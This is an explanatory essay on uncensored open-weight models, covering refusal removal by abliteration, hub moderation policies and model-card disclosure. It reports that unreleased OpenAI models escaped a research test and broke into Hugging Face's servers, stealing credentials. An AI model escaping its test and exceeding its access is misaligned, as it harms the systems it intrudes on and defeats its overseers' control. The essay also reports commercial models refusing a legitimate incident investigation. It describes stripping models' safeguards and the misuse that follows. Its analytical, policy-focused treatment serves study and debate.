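Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular program that automatically removes a model's refusals, also sees a model as a tool. He compares AI to a search engine in an NPR report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026), and says that criminals use it because they use tools of every kind. He calls the training that makes a model refuse "censorship". In November, the journalist Stokel-Walker quoted him in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) as saying that removing it merely turns a model into an "answering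 machine".

A search engine may return the same facts as a chat model, but a chat model can also encourage the person asking. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some of the altered models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. He worried most about isolated people whom a model might encourage.

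Weidmann's stronger argument is about the power of the very few companies that decide what their models may discuss, which in Weidmann's view creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann also fears that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, they will keep their advantage forever. Even someone who agrees with most of OpenAI's choices today therefore has a reason to want uncensored models, since the company could choose differently tomorrow. But the argument does not show that everyone should have help with every request, and the companies would still have the most capable models.

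### When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face

The best practical example for this side came from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into the company's servers, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team then tried to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

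The team first sent the log to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. According to Forkast, the model has an MIT licence, so no use restriction applied either. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

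The intruders were unreleased OpenAI models. According to The Stack, OpenAI said they had escaped from a research test and were trying to solve a cybersecurity task. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. So the refusals had blocked people investigating an intrusion by models from a company that trains its public models to refuse.

People who already favoured open models used the case to argue for them. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". He has an obvious interest in the question, but that does not change what happened to the requests. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. In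 The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the breach a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson in its own account. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed one. It named Z.ai's own release and did not mention a derivative with its refusals removed. The breach is therefore good evidence for having open weights and running them privately. It is weaker evidence for uncensored models, although a team whose open model refused the work would want to be able to change the model.

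Smaller organisations might find the advice hard to follow because GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a company without expensive hardware could analyse an attack, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers would be enough.

OpenAI prefers to give powerful models to defenders and withhold them from everyone else. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, describes how the company began in 2026 to release its hacking capabilities only to "trusted defenders". This could have spared Hugging Face's investigators the refusals without also equipping criminals. But it helps only those who apply in time and whom OpenAI accepts, and it lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, which is Weidmann's objection.

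### Customs among people who change models

People who fine-tune and repackage models have their own informal norms. For example, they usually credit the base model. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research firm 10a Labs (2026) collected more than 12,000 repositories connected with removing safeguards and established the origin of the underlying model in all but 6.3% of them. Most of the exceptions were repackaged copies of models with custom names.

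Makers also label uncensored models in the model's name or in tags on its page. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026. Publishers choose the tags themselves, and a tag is as much an advertisement as a warning. One of the largest redistributors looked for these labels when selecting models to compress. Makers are less consistent about saying how they uncensored a model, and they gave no indication of the technique for 21% of the original uncensored models in 10a Labs' collection.

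Some makers publish a refusal score, the share of harmful requests that the model still turns down. Stokel-Walker describes one who claimed a score of 7.5%. Makers advertise a low score like this, though it would embarrass a company releasing a chatbot. They run the tests themselves and can choose the questions, so users may learn very little from comparing two scores.

A good score is worthless if the model loses its other abilities, so makers also try to preserve them. They do not always succeed. A hobbyist's audit on Hugging Face compared altered versions of one model and found that the most popular one had lost the most ability, and that several versions with different names were identical copies. The audit is also an example of the norm, since its writer took the trouble to check other people's claims.

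Forum users similarly punish exaggeration with public criticism. When one developer released a tool with a list of supposedly new techniques, commenters on a programmers' forum objected that nobody had published or carefully tested them, and predicted that some would ruin the model. Such criticism may lose a developer some respect among specialists, but it evidently does not stop a damaged model from becoming popular with people who never read the criticism.

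Redistributors customarily convert models on request. The largest one in 10a Labs' study runs a public system where people ask for compressed copies of particular models, and it has attracted about 3,000 discussions. The account describes itself as a team and has automated part of the work. The service helps people with ordinary computers considerably, and it lets users influence which models become easy to run.

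These norms mostly protect people who download models against broken files and false descriptions. They do much less to protect anyone those people might harm. A few makers ask visitors to accept conditions before downloading, but the usual rule is Hartford's, that the user is responsible.

### How uncensored models spread

10a Labs published its study in September 2026. It searched Hugging Face for terms that suggest a model's safeguards are gone, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific makers. This produced 17,727 candidates that had appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest fell into four groups:

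| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

Models with deliberately weakened refusals had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, but the number varied widely. One maker released 192 such models, and other people released about 1,800 copies of them.

At least 1,055 accounts made original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Redistribution was far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. Those three were not fully independent, because one describes itself as part of another's team. That account had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 6% of its output was uncensored, so it probably passed on many uncensored models without anyone giving much thought to their values.

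A few accounts make most of the compressed models that people with laptops rely on, which complicates the idea that each user decides what a model refuses. The people involved are not all hobbyists. A company that sells access to AI models commissioned an uncensored one, and the same few accounts produced many of the 73 repackaged versions.

In the four and a half months after Weidmann's tool appeared in November 2025, makers published an average of about 338 new originals a month, up from about 89. Removing refusals had once required some knowledge of a model's internals, but by then it took little money or skill.

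10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The firm classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

The malicious group behind that last figure includes programs for hacking, fraud and malware, but also programs producing content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which need not be criminal. The firm classed all the remaining applications as ambiguous, so even a program that summarises documents could not count as harmless. The study also counted projects rather than the people using them, so it does not show that a quarter of use is malicious.

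There are other reasons to treat the numbers as estimates. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The study missed private projects and sites such as the Chinese hub ModelScope, and GitHub's limits on search results probably hid some applications in Asian languages. The study also counted repositories, so it may have counted the same weights more than once.

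Two earlier studies make the general scale believable. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 modified repositories from Hugging Face. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified about 11,000 uncensored models by tracing how others were related to a small known set. The three studies used different methods and definitions, so the increase in their counts is not a growth rate.

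### What easy copies add

Defenders of uncensored models often point out that a determined criminal could remove a model's refusals without help. Critics accept this, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a site offering the finished model to everyone is different from a criminal doing the work privately. Many people who would not learn how to alter a model might still download one that someone else had altered.

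The evidence on applications supports Woodward. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The number began to climb in mid-2025, months before Weidmann's tool came out, but it should have followed the supply of models if people could easily make do with any model. 10a Labs connects the rise with Ollama, a program that fetches and runs a model with one command. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications, against 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Developers have more technical skill than most people, yet they evidently preferred whatever was easiest to install, and would-be fraudsters probably do too.

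NPR's report describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted help making scam calls and another recommended Weidmann's tool. It also mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that criminals were increasingly building paid services on such models. These examples show that misuse happens, but not how often or how much the models helped.

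Download counts cannot settle that either. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for more than 6,000 models that their publishers had labelled as free of safeguards. Some of those downloads were automated, and many of the people who made the rest may have wanted fiction, pornography or a model that argued less.

The risk depends heavily on what the model can do. An uncensored model that writes clumsy scam emails adds little to what criminals already have. But Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a successor to the model Hugging Face had used, could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The convenience of a ready-made copy is therefore more worrying than it was when Hartford wrote his essay in 2023, though the copy is also more useful to defenders.

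Some of the people closest to the work are undecided. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, warned NPR that anyone can now run a powerful model for "great things and terrible things", but also said that models without safeguards help with catching criminals and with security research. Hunter thought the police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

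Most of these uses require an uncensored model, but not all of them require a public site that offers one to every visitor. If a hub declined to host one, Hartford could still alter a model on his own computer and ask it whatever he liked. The novelist and the security teacher's students would have a harder time, because they rely on someone else to alter a model and post it where they can find it.

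## The case for rules set by the sites that host models

Supporters of host-made rules think the wording of a model's licence matters less in practice than how easily strangers can find and install the model, which hubs control directly.

Suppose someone retrains Heron, the invented text model, to write scam messages and uploads it as Heron-Scam. Heron's developer may never hear of it, but the hub has the files, their description and the uploader's account on its own servers. Staff can disable the page within hours of a complaint, without going to court or needing the developer's help, because the site's rules are part of its terms of service. ConductAtlas' *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service as Binding Agreement*, an archived extract from Hugging Face's policy, shows that anyone who uses the site consents to its rules. The rules also cover models under MIT or Apache 2.0, whose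 developers have given up any legal say over use.

Hosts have been cautious about using this power. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), staff accepted that a host is responsible for harm it might amplify but rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of openness. They wanted intermediate measures, such as making a model less visible or requiring people to request access, so that researchers could still study it. Gorwa and Veale found that hosts generally hesitate to act against any model with a plausible good use, and prefer to make it harder to reach rather than remove it.

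### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can check a post against the rules by reading it, but a model's weights are a file of numbers, so staff can find out what the model will produce only by running it on the prompts they think to try.

Some models contain copies of material they were trained on. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. They argue that if a simple prompt brings out an illegal text or image, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed file of that material. A model can also produce things that weren't in its training data, such as a person's recognisable voice saying words they never said, or a biography that connects someone's work page with posts from their student days. Hub staff often can't see the training data, and even if they could, they would struggle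 to predict such combinations.

Models are easiest to judge when their makers admit to a single harmful purpose. DeepNude, released in 2019, did nothing but alter photographs of clothed women to make them appear naked. But makers can leave the purpose unstated, and some on Civitai used coded training terms to reproduce a person's likeness without naming the person.

Civitai hosted some models that depicted celebrities and others that produced pornography, and users could combine them to make pornography of a celebrity. A moderator who looked at either model alone might have found nothing wrong with it.

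Hosts therefore have to decide how to judge a model. According to Gorwa and Veale, they can consider what its maker intended, how people have misused it, or what it could do, which roughly correspond to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. Intention is the easiest to check, since staff can read the title and model card, but a rule based on it favours discreet uploaders. Staff need evidence from outside the hub to act on misuse, and by the time they have it, someone has already been harmed. A rule about what a model could do would catch discreet uploaders, but it would also catch most capable models, including the version of Heron that a teacher retrained for a computer security class.

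### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy uses all three tests. It forbids software "designed to" break into systems and sexual content "used for" harassment. It also requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured this version in August 2026.

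The policy extract in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* also bans hate speech, bullying, any sexual content involving minors, sexual content created without explicit consent, and other people's private information. Elsewhere the policy bans things that have little to do with a model's values, such as mining cryptocurrency on the hub or offering rewards for likes.

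Consent is the main principle behind the list. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explained that the company emphasised consent because AI had raised new questions about people's rights over their work, image and privacy, and the law was still changing. This covers consent to what visitors see on the site and to how models represent people. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, staff may also act against content outside the listed categories, with consent as "a core value".

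Consent works well as a test for a sexual deepfake, because the deepfake shows a particular person who did or did not agree to it. It is less helpful for a model that writes malware or gives instructions for explosives, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Staff have to rely there on the other prohibitions or on their own judgement.

### From report to appeal

Some checks happen before anyone complains. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that the security company Protect AI scans models on the site for malicious code. The scan protects people from files that would attack their computers, but it isn't meant to find a model that would write malware for them.

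Visitors to Hugging Face can report a model from a menu on its page by choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describing the problem. This opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the moderation team, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The company asks model owners to make reasonable efforts to address reports, and its staff can join the discussion. In 2023 the company said it would intervene "only when necessary".

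If staff do act, the policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* gives them several options. They can ask the uploader to change the model or its page, lower the model's ranking, add a warning label, restrict interactions, disable or remove the model, or suspend or close the account. The policy says actions "may include" these, so staff can choose others too.

In 2023 a user could propose the "Not For All Audiences" label by editing the model card, but it appeared only once the author accepted the edit. Under the current policy, staff can add it. Visitors to a labelled page see a warning they can click past, and anyone can turn the warnings off in their account settings. The label helps people avoid violent or sexual material, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who is looking for it.

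Gating gives the uploader more control over who downloads a model. In its 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face said it might ask the owner of a high-risk model to turn gating on. Hugging Face then passes the downloader's contact details to the owner, but Gorwa and Veale point out that it did not verify them, and suggest that the arrangement could be "friction theatre". Meta used a stricter version for Llama 2, which people could download only if their email address was on a list Meta supplied. Even then, the owner doesn't learn what people do with the model. When Hugging Face staff discussed GPT-4chan, they concluded that no licence or gate would ensure people used it only for research.

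Staff do not have to try these milder steps first. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action" under the policy, so staff may remove a model before any discussion.

An uploader who disagrees with a decision by Hugging Face can first appeal to the company itself by emailing arguments and evidence to its legal address. According to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*, EU law then lets someone who is still dissatisfied take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, and Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith.

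Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure. The copyright owner sends a takedown notice, and the uploader can answer with a counter-notification. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action. This gives the uploader a clearer timetable than the policy gives someone accused of hosting a harmful model.

### One model with two descriptions

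Suppose two people upload the same copy of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model, with its refusals removed. One describes it as a general assistant that answers every question, while the other advertises it for offensive hacking.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the two relevant clauses, one of which forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The general assistant probably complies with this clause, since its maker removed refusals on every subject and may have had novelists in mind. The advertised copy probably breaches it, though its uploader could reasonably argue that companies hire people to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and that such attacks are offensive but authorised.

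The other clause forbids content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". This wording fits a virus better than a language model, which does nothing until someone prompts it. If the clause covers any model that will write malware when asked, it forbids both copies and many ordinary models. If it covers only models whose makers intend them to write malware, the general assistant is again allowed.

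On the narrower reading, the policy is largely a rule about advertising. That has some value, because would-be attackers can use advertisements to find which model to download. But the second uploader could comply by deleting a few words from the page, without changing the model. Staff could use their discretion to go beyond the listed categories and remove both copies, but uploaders would then have little way of knowing what the hub allows.

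Something close to this happened in October 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber" but left up, behind a gate, a similarly named version from the same maker that lacked the words "for offensive cyber". This fits the narrower reading, but another maker's version described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" also stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference.

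### How three hubs treat sexual deepfakes

GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai all object to sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them, but their written rules apply to different things:

| Hub | What the rule forbids | What staff examine |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Projects that are designed for, promote or in any way suggest using AI tools to make such images | The project's settings, marketing, instructions, links and user support |
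| Hugging Face | Sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent | The content, its origin, and how people have handled and used it |
| Civitai (2023) | Images showing real people in a sexual or suggestive way | Uploaded images, plus new images from models tagged as depicting a real person |

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* is the most useful of the three for judging a tool. It lists evidence that outsiders could also check, and it applies even when the only incriminating material is on a site that the maker links to from the page. It still allows a general image editor that can undress people in images if nothing about the project suggests that use.

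Hugging Face's wording leaves more room for argument, because a model that can draw a real person's face is not itself a sexual image. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* makes this point about models that had moved there from Civitai. They can reproduce someone's likeness, but they produce sexual content only if a user asks for it. A person who finds such a model of themselves might reasonably say that they never consented to it, but the policy does not clearly settle whether that is enough to make the model a violation.

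Civitai had almost no rules when it opened in late 2022. Its staff said they had copied their terms from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". By late 2023 the site allowed models of real people, but said images should show them in clothes fit for a "conservative high school dress code". Software checked every uploaded image, and a person reviewed new images from models tagged as depicting someone real. The uploader supplied the tag, so anyone planning to break the rule could avoid human review by leaving the tag off.

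In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. The new rule is much easier to apply, since moderators no longer have to guess what someone will do with a model. It also removes harmless models, such as one that puts a consenting comedian into cartoons.

Gorwa and Veale compared eleven model marketplaces in November 2023 and found that detailed rules for models were unusual. Nine marketplaces had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than the content people generated or how they used a model.

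### Who writes the rules

Hugging Face's staff write its policy and moderate its content. The company's first terms of service, from May 2021, required little of content except that it be lawful and not misleading. In August 2022, two months after the argument over GPT-4chan, the company published guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only opened a public discussion and asked for feedback. The June 2023 revision, which staff from several teams drafted, put all content under one policy.

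Users can comment by email or argue in the discussion pages, but they have no vote. Once Hugging Face posts a change, anyone who keeps using the site for ten days has accepted it. BigScience's volunteers helped draft and adopt the charter for their own model, BLOOM, but people who later downloaded the model had no more say over its terms than Hugging Face's users have over the site's rules.

The company also enforces some rules it did not write. Its 2023 policy counted a breach of a model's licence as grounds for removal, and the hub let uploaders choose almost any licence, so staff had to interpret terms written by other people. In one case, they cited a software project's ban on "political activities" when removing a model that appears to have imitated Xi Jinping singing. Gorwa and Veale argue that when a hub has to enforce licences itself, the licences become a more expensive and less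 consistent form of content moderation.

GitHub's users have had more influence at least once. In March 2021 the site removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Security researchers routinely publish such code after a fix is available, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, which owns it. GitHub then drafted a ban on malware that supported ongoing attacks and asked for comments. The final rule was narrower. It banned using GitHub's servers to deliver malware during an attack, but still let people share such code for study.

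This is a good argument for consultation, but a hub that consults only its users will hear mostly from people who want to upload and download files. Security researchers use GitHub every day, so they could explain how the draft would hurt their work. A woman whose former partner makes fake nudes of her may never have heard of the site that hosts the model he used.

### Are hosts accountable?

Critics can point out that Hugging Face's terms let it remove content at its "sole discretion", much as OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will discuss. Anyone who distrusts the power of a few AI companies has reason to distrust a dominant hub too, particularly one that has agreed to be sold to Nvidia. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models "from every model builder" after the sale, but users would have no vote on whether it did.

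Hugging Face replies that it handles disputes in the open. A public report lets the developer answer the complaint and other people correct either side. GPT-4chan is the best example. Kilcher defended the project on its discussion page, senior staff gave their reasons there, and the page stayed up after they blocked the files. Users of large social networks rarely see moderators explain themselves this way.

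The company has not always worked like that. When it removed the Xi Jinping models, their discussion pages disappeared too. Gorwa and Veale also doubt that staff can debate every controversial case as a hub grows. Hugging Face had about 300,000 models when they were writing and now has more than 3 million. People who complain may also not want a public thread, for example when they report a model for making fake nudes of them.

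GitHub has tried to make disputes fairer by helping developers, the weaker side. After a music industry complaint led it to remove a popular video downloader, it took legal advice, restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. Between June 2021 and September 2023 it offered to connect developers with legal help in more than forty cases. Gorwa and Veale could not tell how many accepted. Developers must identify themselves to reply formally to a copyright claim, which may deter those who work anonymously from replying.

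Published records would let outsiders check whether a hub applies its rules evenly. GitHub publishes the full text of the government requests and copyright notices it receives. Hugging Face has a public collection of takedown notices, which held ten in November 2023. Staff had redacted part of the notice about one Xi Jinping model, and a related removal had no notice. Such collections leave out models that staff removed on their own initiative and reports that staff rejected, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how often complaints succeed.

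In July 2026 US senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face for some of the missing figures, after researchers and journalists reported that people could easily make sexual deepfakes with tools on the site. In a letter on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many such tools the company had identified, how many it had removed or otherwise acted against, and what review they went through before becoming public. She also asked whether the company had tried to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform. It had reportedly said this was not technically possible, although the tools run in a web browser through its own site, where it might seem well placed to check what people do with them.

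## The case for disclosure through model cards

A model's weights do not show what it will refuse, so someone choosing between the invented models Heron and Heron-Classroom has to rely on what their makers wrote about them. People who favour disclosure think a community should put its effort into these descriptions. Uploaders would state where a model came from, how they changed it and how it behaves, and users would pick the model that suits them.

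Disclosure through model cards doesn't require anyone to decide whose values are right. If the cards are accurate, a security teacher can find a model that explains attacks and a primary school can find one that won't. Disclosure forbids nothing, so it is compatible with both permissive and restrictive licences. It also helps people who want stricter rules. An application builder needs to know which refusals a fine-tuner removed before deciding what filters to add, and a hub's moderators often have little information about a model besides its description.

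A model card mainly protects the person who reads it. The victim of a sexual deepfake gains nothing from an accurate card for the model that made it, and the card may have helped the culprit find that model. The case for disclosure is strongest where the person choosing the model is also the one a bad choice would harm.

### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model. They took inspiration from the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. AI developers supplied little like this, so people often discovered a model's faults when those faults harmed them. For example, Joy Buolamwini found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She later helped show that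 such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

The proposed card had nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Most distinctively, developers would break down their results by group, such as age or sex, and by combinations of groups. In one example, a smile-detection program too often judged older men to be smiling when they weren't. Its card listed drawing cartoon smiles on photographs among the suitable uses, and detecting emotions as an unsuitable one.

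Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to write a card only after a careful review had found that a model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks. On a public hub, anyone can upload a model without such a review. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

The model card format suited models that did a single task. A chat model can do thousands of tasks, and a table of error rates by age and sex shows little about which requests it will refuse.

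### What Hugging Face asks for

Margaret Mitchell, the paper's first author, later joined Hugging Face, which made the model card the main text on a model's page. In 2022 the company published a guidebook with a new template, advice on each section and a tool for writing cards without programming.

A card now starts with a block of machine-readable fields, which the hub uses for labels, links and search filters. If an uploader names a training dataset that the hub hosts, for example, the model's page links to the dataset's page. The rest of the card is free text. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* encourages people to complete as many sections as they can but makes none compulsory.

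| Part of the card | Status | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The card itself | Optional | A text file |
| Licence, base model, datasets, language, task | Prompted | Machine-readable fields |
| Test results | Prompted | Fields, free text or both |
| Intended use, misuse, bias, risks, limits | Prompted | Free text |
| Tests for child safety, sexual images made without consent, and violence | Prompted, but marked optional | Free text |
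| Refusal rates, warnings, labels such as "uncensored" | Custom | Free text or tags |

The prompts come from Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, where uploaders predict how people may misuse a model and state what users should not do with it. No prompt covers what the model refuses or whether its refusals differ from the base model's. The teacher could therefore complete the template for Heron-Classroom without mentioning the main reason the model exists.

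The template is also designed for a team. It assigns the sections on bias and risk to a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer, ethicist or rights advocate who can analyse how technology and society interact. Few hobbyists have such a person to consult.

Readers may not ask for this information either. In a user study by Hugging Face, people most often wanted to know a model's task, its training data and how to run it. They mentioned bias, limitations and the licence less often. The answers are too few to generalise from, but they fit what uploaders usually write.

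### What uploaders write

The best early count comes from Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, who studied every model on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of the 74,970 models had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to find out which sections the cards contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models with cards |
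|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Uploaders wrote most about how they had built a model, and much less about how well it worked or where it failed. Cards were also becoming less likely to include a limitations or evaluation section. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses.

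Disclaimers appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most popular models, compared with 11.6% overall. Developers with large audiences evidently saw a reason to warn people, though writing a line such as "not intended for production" takes much less work than testing the model.

Environmental impact was the rarest section, and 542 of the 639 cards that had one contained text that model-building software had inserted automatically. People are more likely to disclose something when a tool does it for them, so automation might improve the other sections too.

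In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the fields for licence and method of reuse empty. Their software predicts the missing entries from a model's tags and its configuration file, which lists the settings a program needs to load the model. With these predictions included, the number of model family lines they could trace through successive changes rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

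A hub could use such software to suggest entries when someone uploads a model. This would help people trace Heron-Classroom back to Heron, but they would learn little about either model's values, because a fine-tuner can remove refusals without changing any of these settings. To document those values, someone still has to question each model and write down what it does.

### What popular cards leave out

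By January 2026 a missing card was no longer the main problem among popular models, since nearly all of the 500 most-downloaded models in Chae and colleagues' sample had one. The researchers report that 376 of the models, or 75.2%, had "safety-specific fields", but this figure is generous because they searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "capabilities", "availability" and "environment". One category, covering chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, matched 256 models. A card that only mentioned a model's coding capabilities would have matched it.

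The number of safety terms in a model card depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained relatively few, and download counts barely predicted the number. Liang and colleagues had found that the top 100 cards were much longer than average, but they compared these with the whole hub, including abandoned experiments. Among models that are already popular, better documentation does not seem to bring more downloads.

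Chae and colleagues identify two omissions relevant to values. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested, what went wrong or what kind of prompt caused it. They also rarely disclose which other models influenced theirs. Hartford complained in 2023 about inherited refusals, which can come from another model's answers in the training data or from another model that grades the responses. A user who gets a strange refusal usually can't find out whether the developer chose it.

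The researchers propose a separate "safety card" to fill these gaps. Developers would name the models that influenced theirs and mark whether that influence extended to "alignment or refusal behavior". They would also record how the model responds to a direct harmful request, a reworded one, a request presented as fiction, a conversation that escalates gradually, and an attempt to break its safeguards. The sample entry for direct requests is a 95% refusal rate. Such an entry would be far more useful than a general warning, particularly to someone comparing a derivative with its base model.

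The card would apply to only one release, so the security teacher could refer to Heron's safety card but not copy it, and would have to add Heron-Classroom to the family history and rerun the tests. Under the template, people who redistribute a model should also run new evaluations. This makes sense in principle because compression might change a model's behaviour, but a redistributor that converts thousands of models would not test each one unless somebody automated the work.

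Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden businesses without informing anyone. They reply that people who build on models are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. This is persuasive about an engineer at a bank, but less so about someone who installs an uncensored model with one command and never opens its Hugging Face page. They also concede that developers will want to describe their own models favorably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hub.

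### A derivative with its refusals removed

The model card for huihui-ai's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated* is a good example of what makers of uncensored models tell users. It has more warnings than many cards but few facts about how the model behaves.

| What huihui-ai discloses | What a user still needs to know |
|---|---|
| The model comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B | Which requests the original refused |
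| The maker removed refusals by abliteration, in a "crude, proof-of-concept" way | Whether the change damaged other abilities |
| Safety filtering is "significantly reduced" | How many requests the model still refuses, and on which subjects |
| The output may be unsuitable for children or public settings | What anyone tested, and what happened |

Even the phrase "safety filtering" is misleading, because abliteration changes the model's weights rather than a filter. A builder who took it literally might look for a setting to restore the filter.

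Visitors must accept the warnings and share their contact information before they can download the files. The maker recommends the model for research and controlled environments, advises users to monitor its output in real time, and makes them "solely responsible for any consequences". The same passages appear on huihui-ai's *Qwen3 14B abliterated*. Featherless, a vendor, summarises very similar ones on its page for a later derivative, *Huihui Qwen3.5 27B Claude 4.6 Opus abliterated*. The disclaimer is evidently standard text, so it doesn't show how these models differ.

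The disclaimer makes it hard for a company that puts the model in a children's app to claim it wasn't warned, and it records who the maker thinks is to blame. But it does not restore the model's refusals, and advice to use the model only for research has no effect on someone who has already decided to use it for something else. A person who receives a scam message written with the model never agreed to its terms.

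Other makers disclose more in fewer words. According to the card for *OusiaResearch/Aureth-4B-Qwen3.5 decensored with Heretic 1.3.0*, the altered model refused 10 of 100 test prompts, down from 84 for the version before it. The maker adds that the model is "quite borked", invents facts and gets stuck in loops, and that the original is heavily censored and "even smug about it". Users learn roughly how often the model will comply and how badly it may perform, but not which subjects the ten refusals covered.

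A refusal score is useful only if it describes the model files posted with it. If someone measures refusals and then trains the model further on a more cautious model's answers, some refusals may return. A card that still listed the old score would then describe an earlier version instead of the one available for download.

### How users press for better cards

Users sometimes demand this information. In *prove it pls*, a post on another altered model's page, the user kalle07 asked the uploader for the model's KL divergence. This estimates how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original's, so a low figure suggests that the maker removed refusals without changing much else. The uploader added a card with a figure of 0.1789.

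The exchange included an informal scale from a third account's page. The top grade, "Absolute Heresy", requires fewer than 10 refusals in 100 prompts and a divergence of about 0.10 or less. A model with more than 25 refusals is graded "Impotent". kalle07 noted that this model had nine refusals and judged it "more or less okay". The uploader replied that the model was a personal project and that anyone dissatisfied could make their own. kalle07 took this well, but remarked on how many models come with no information at all.

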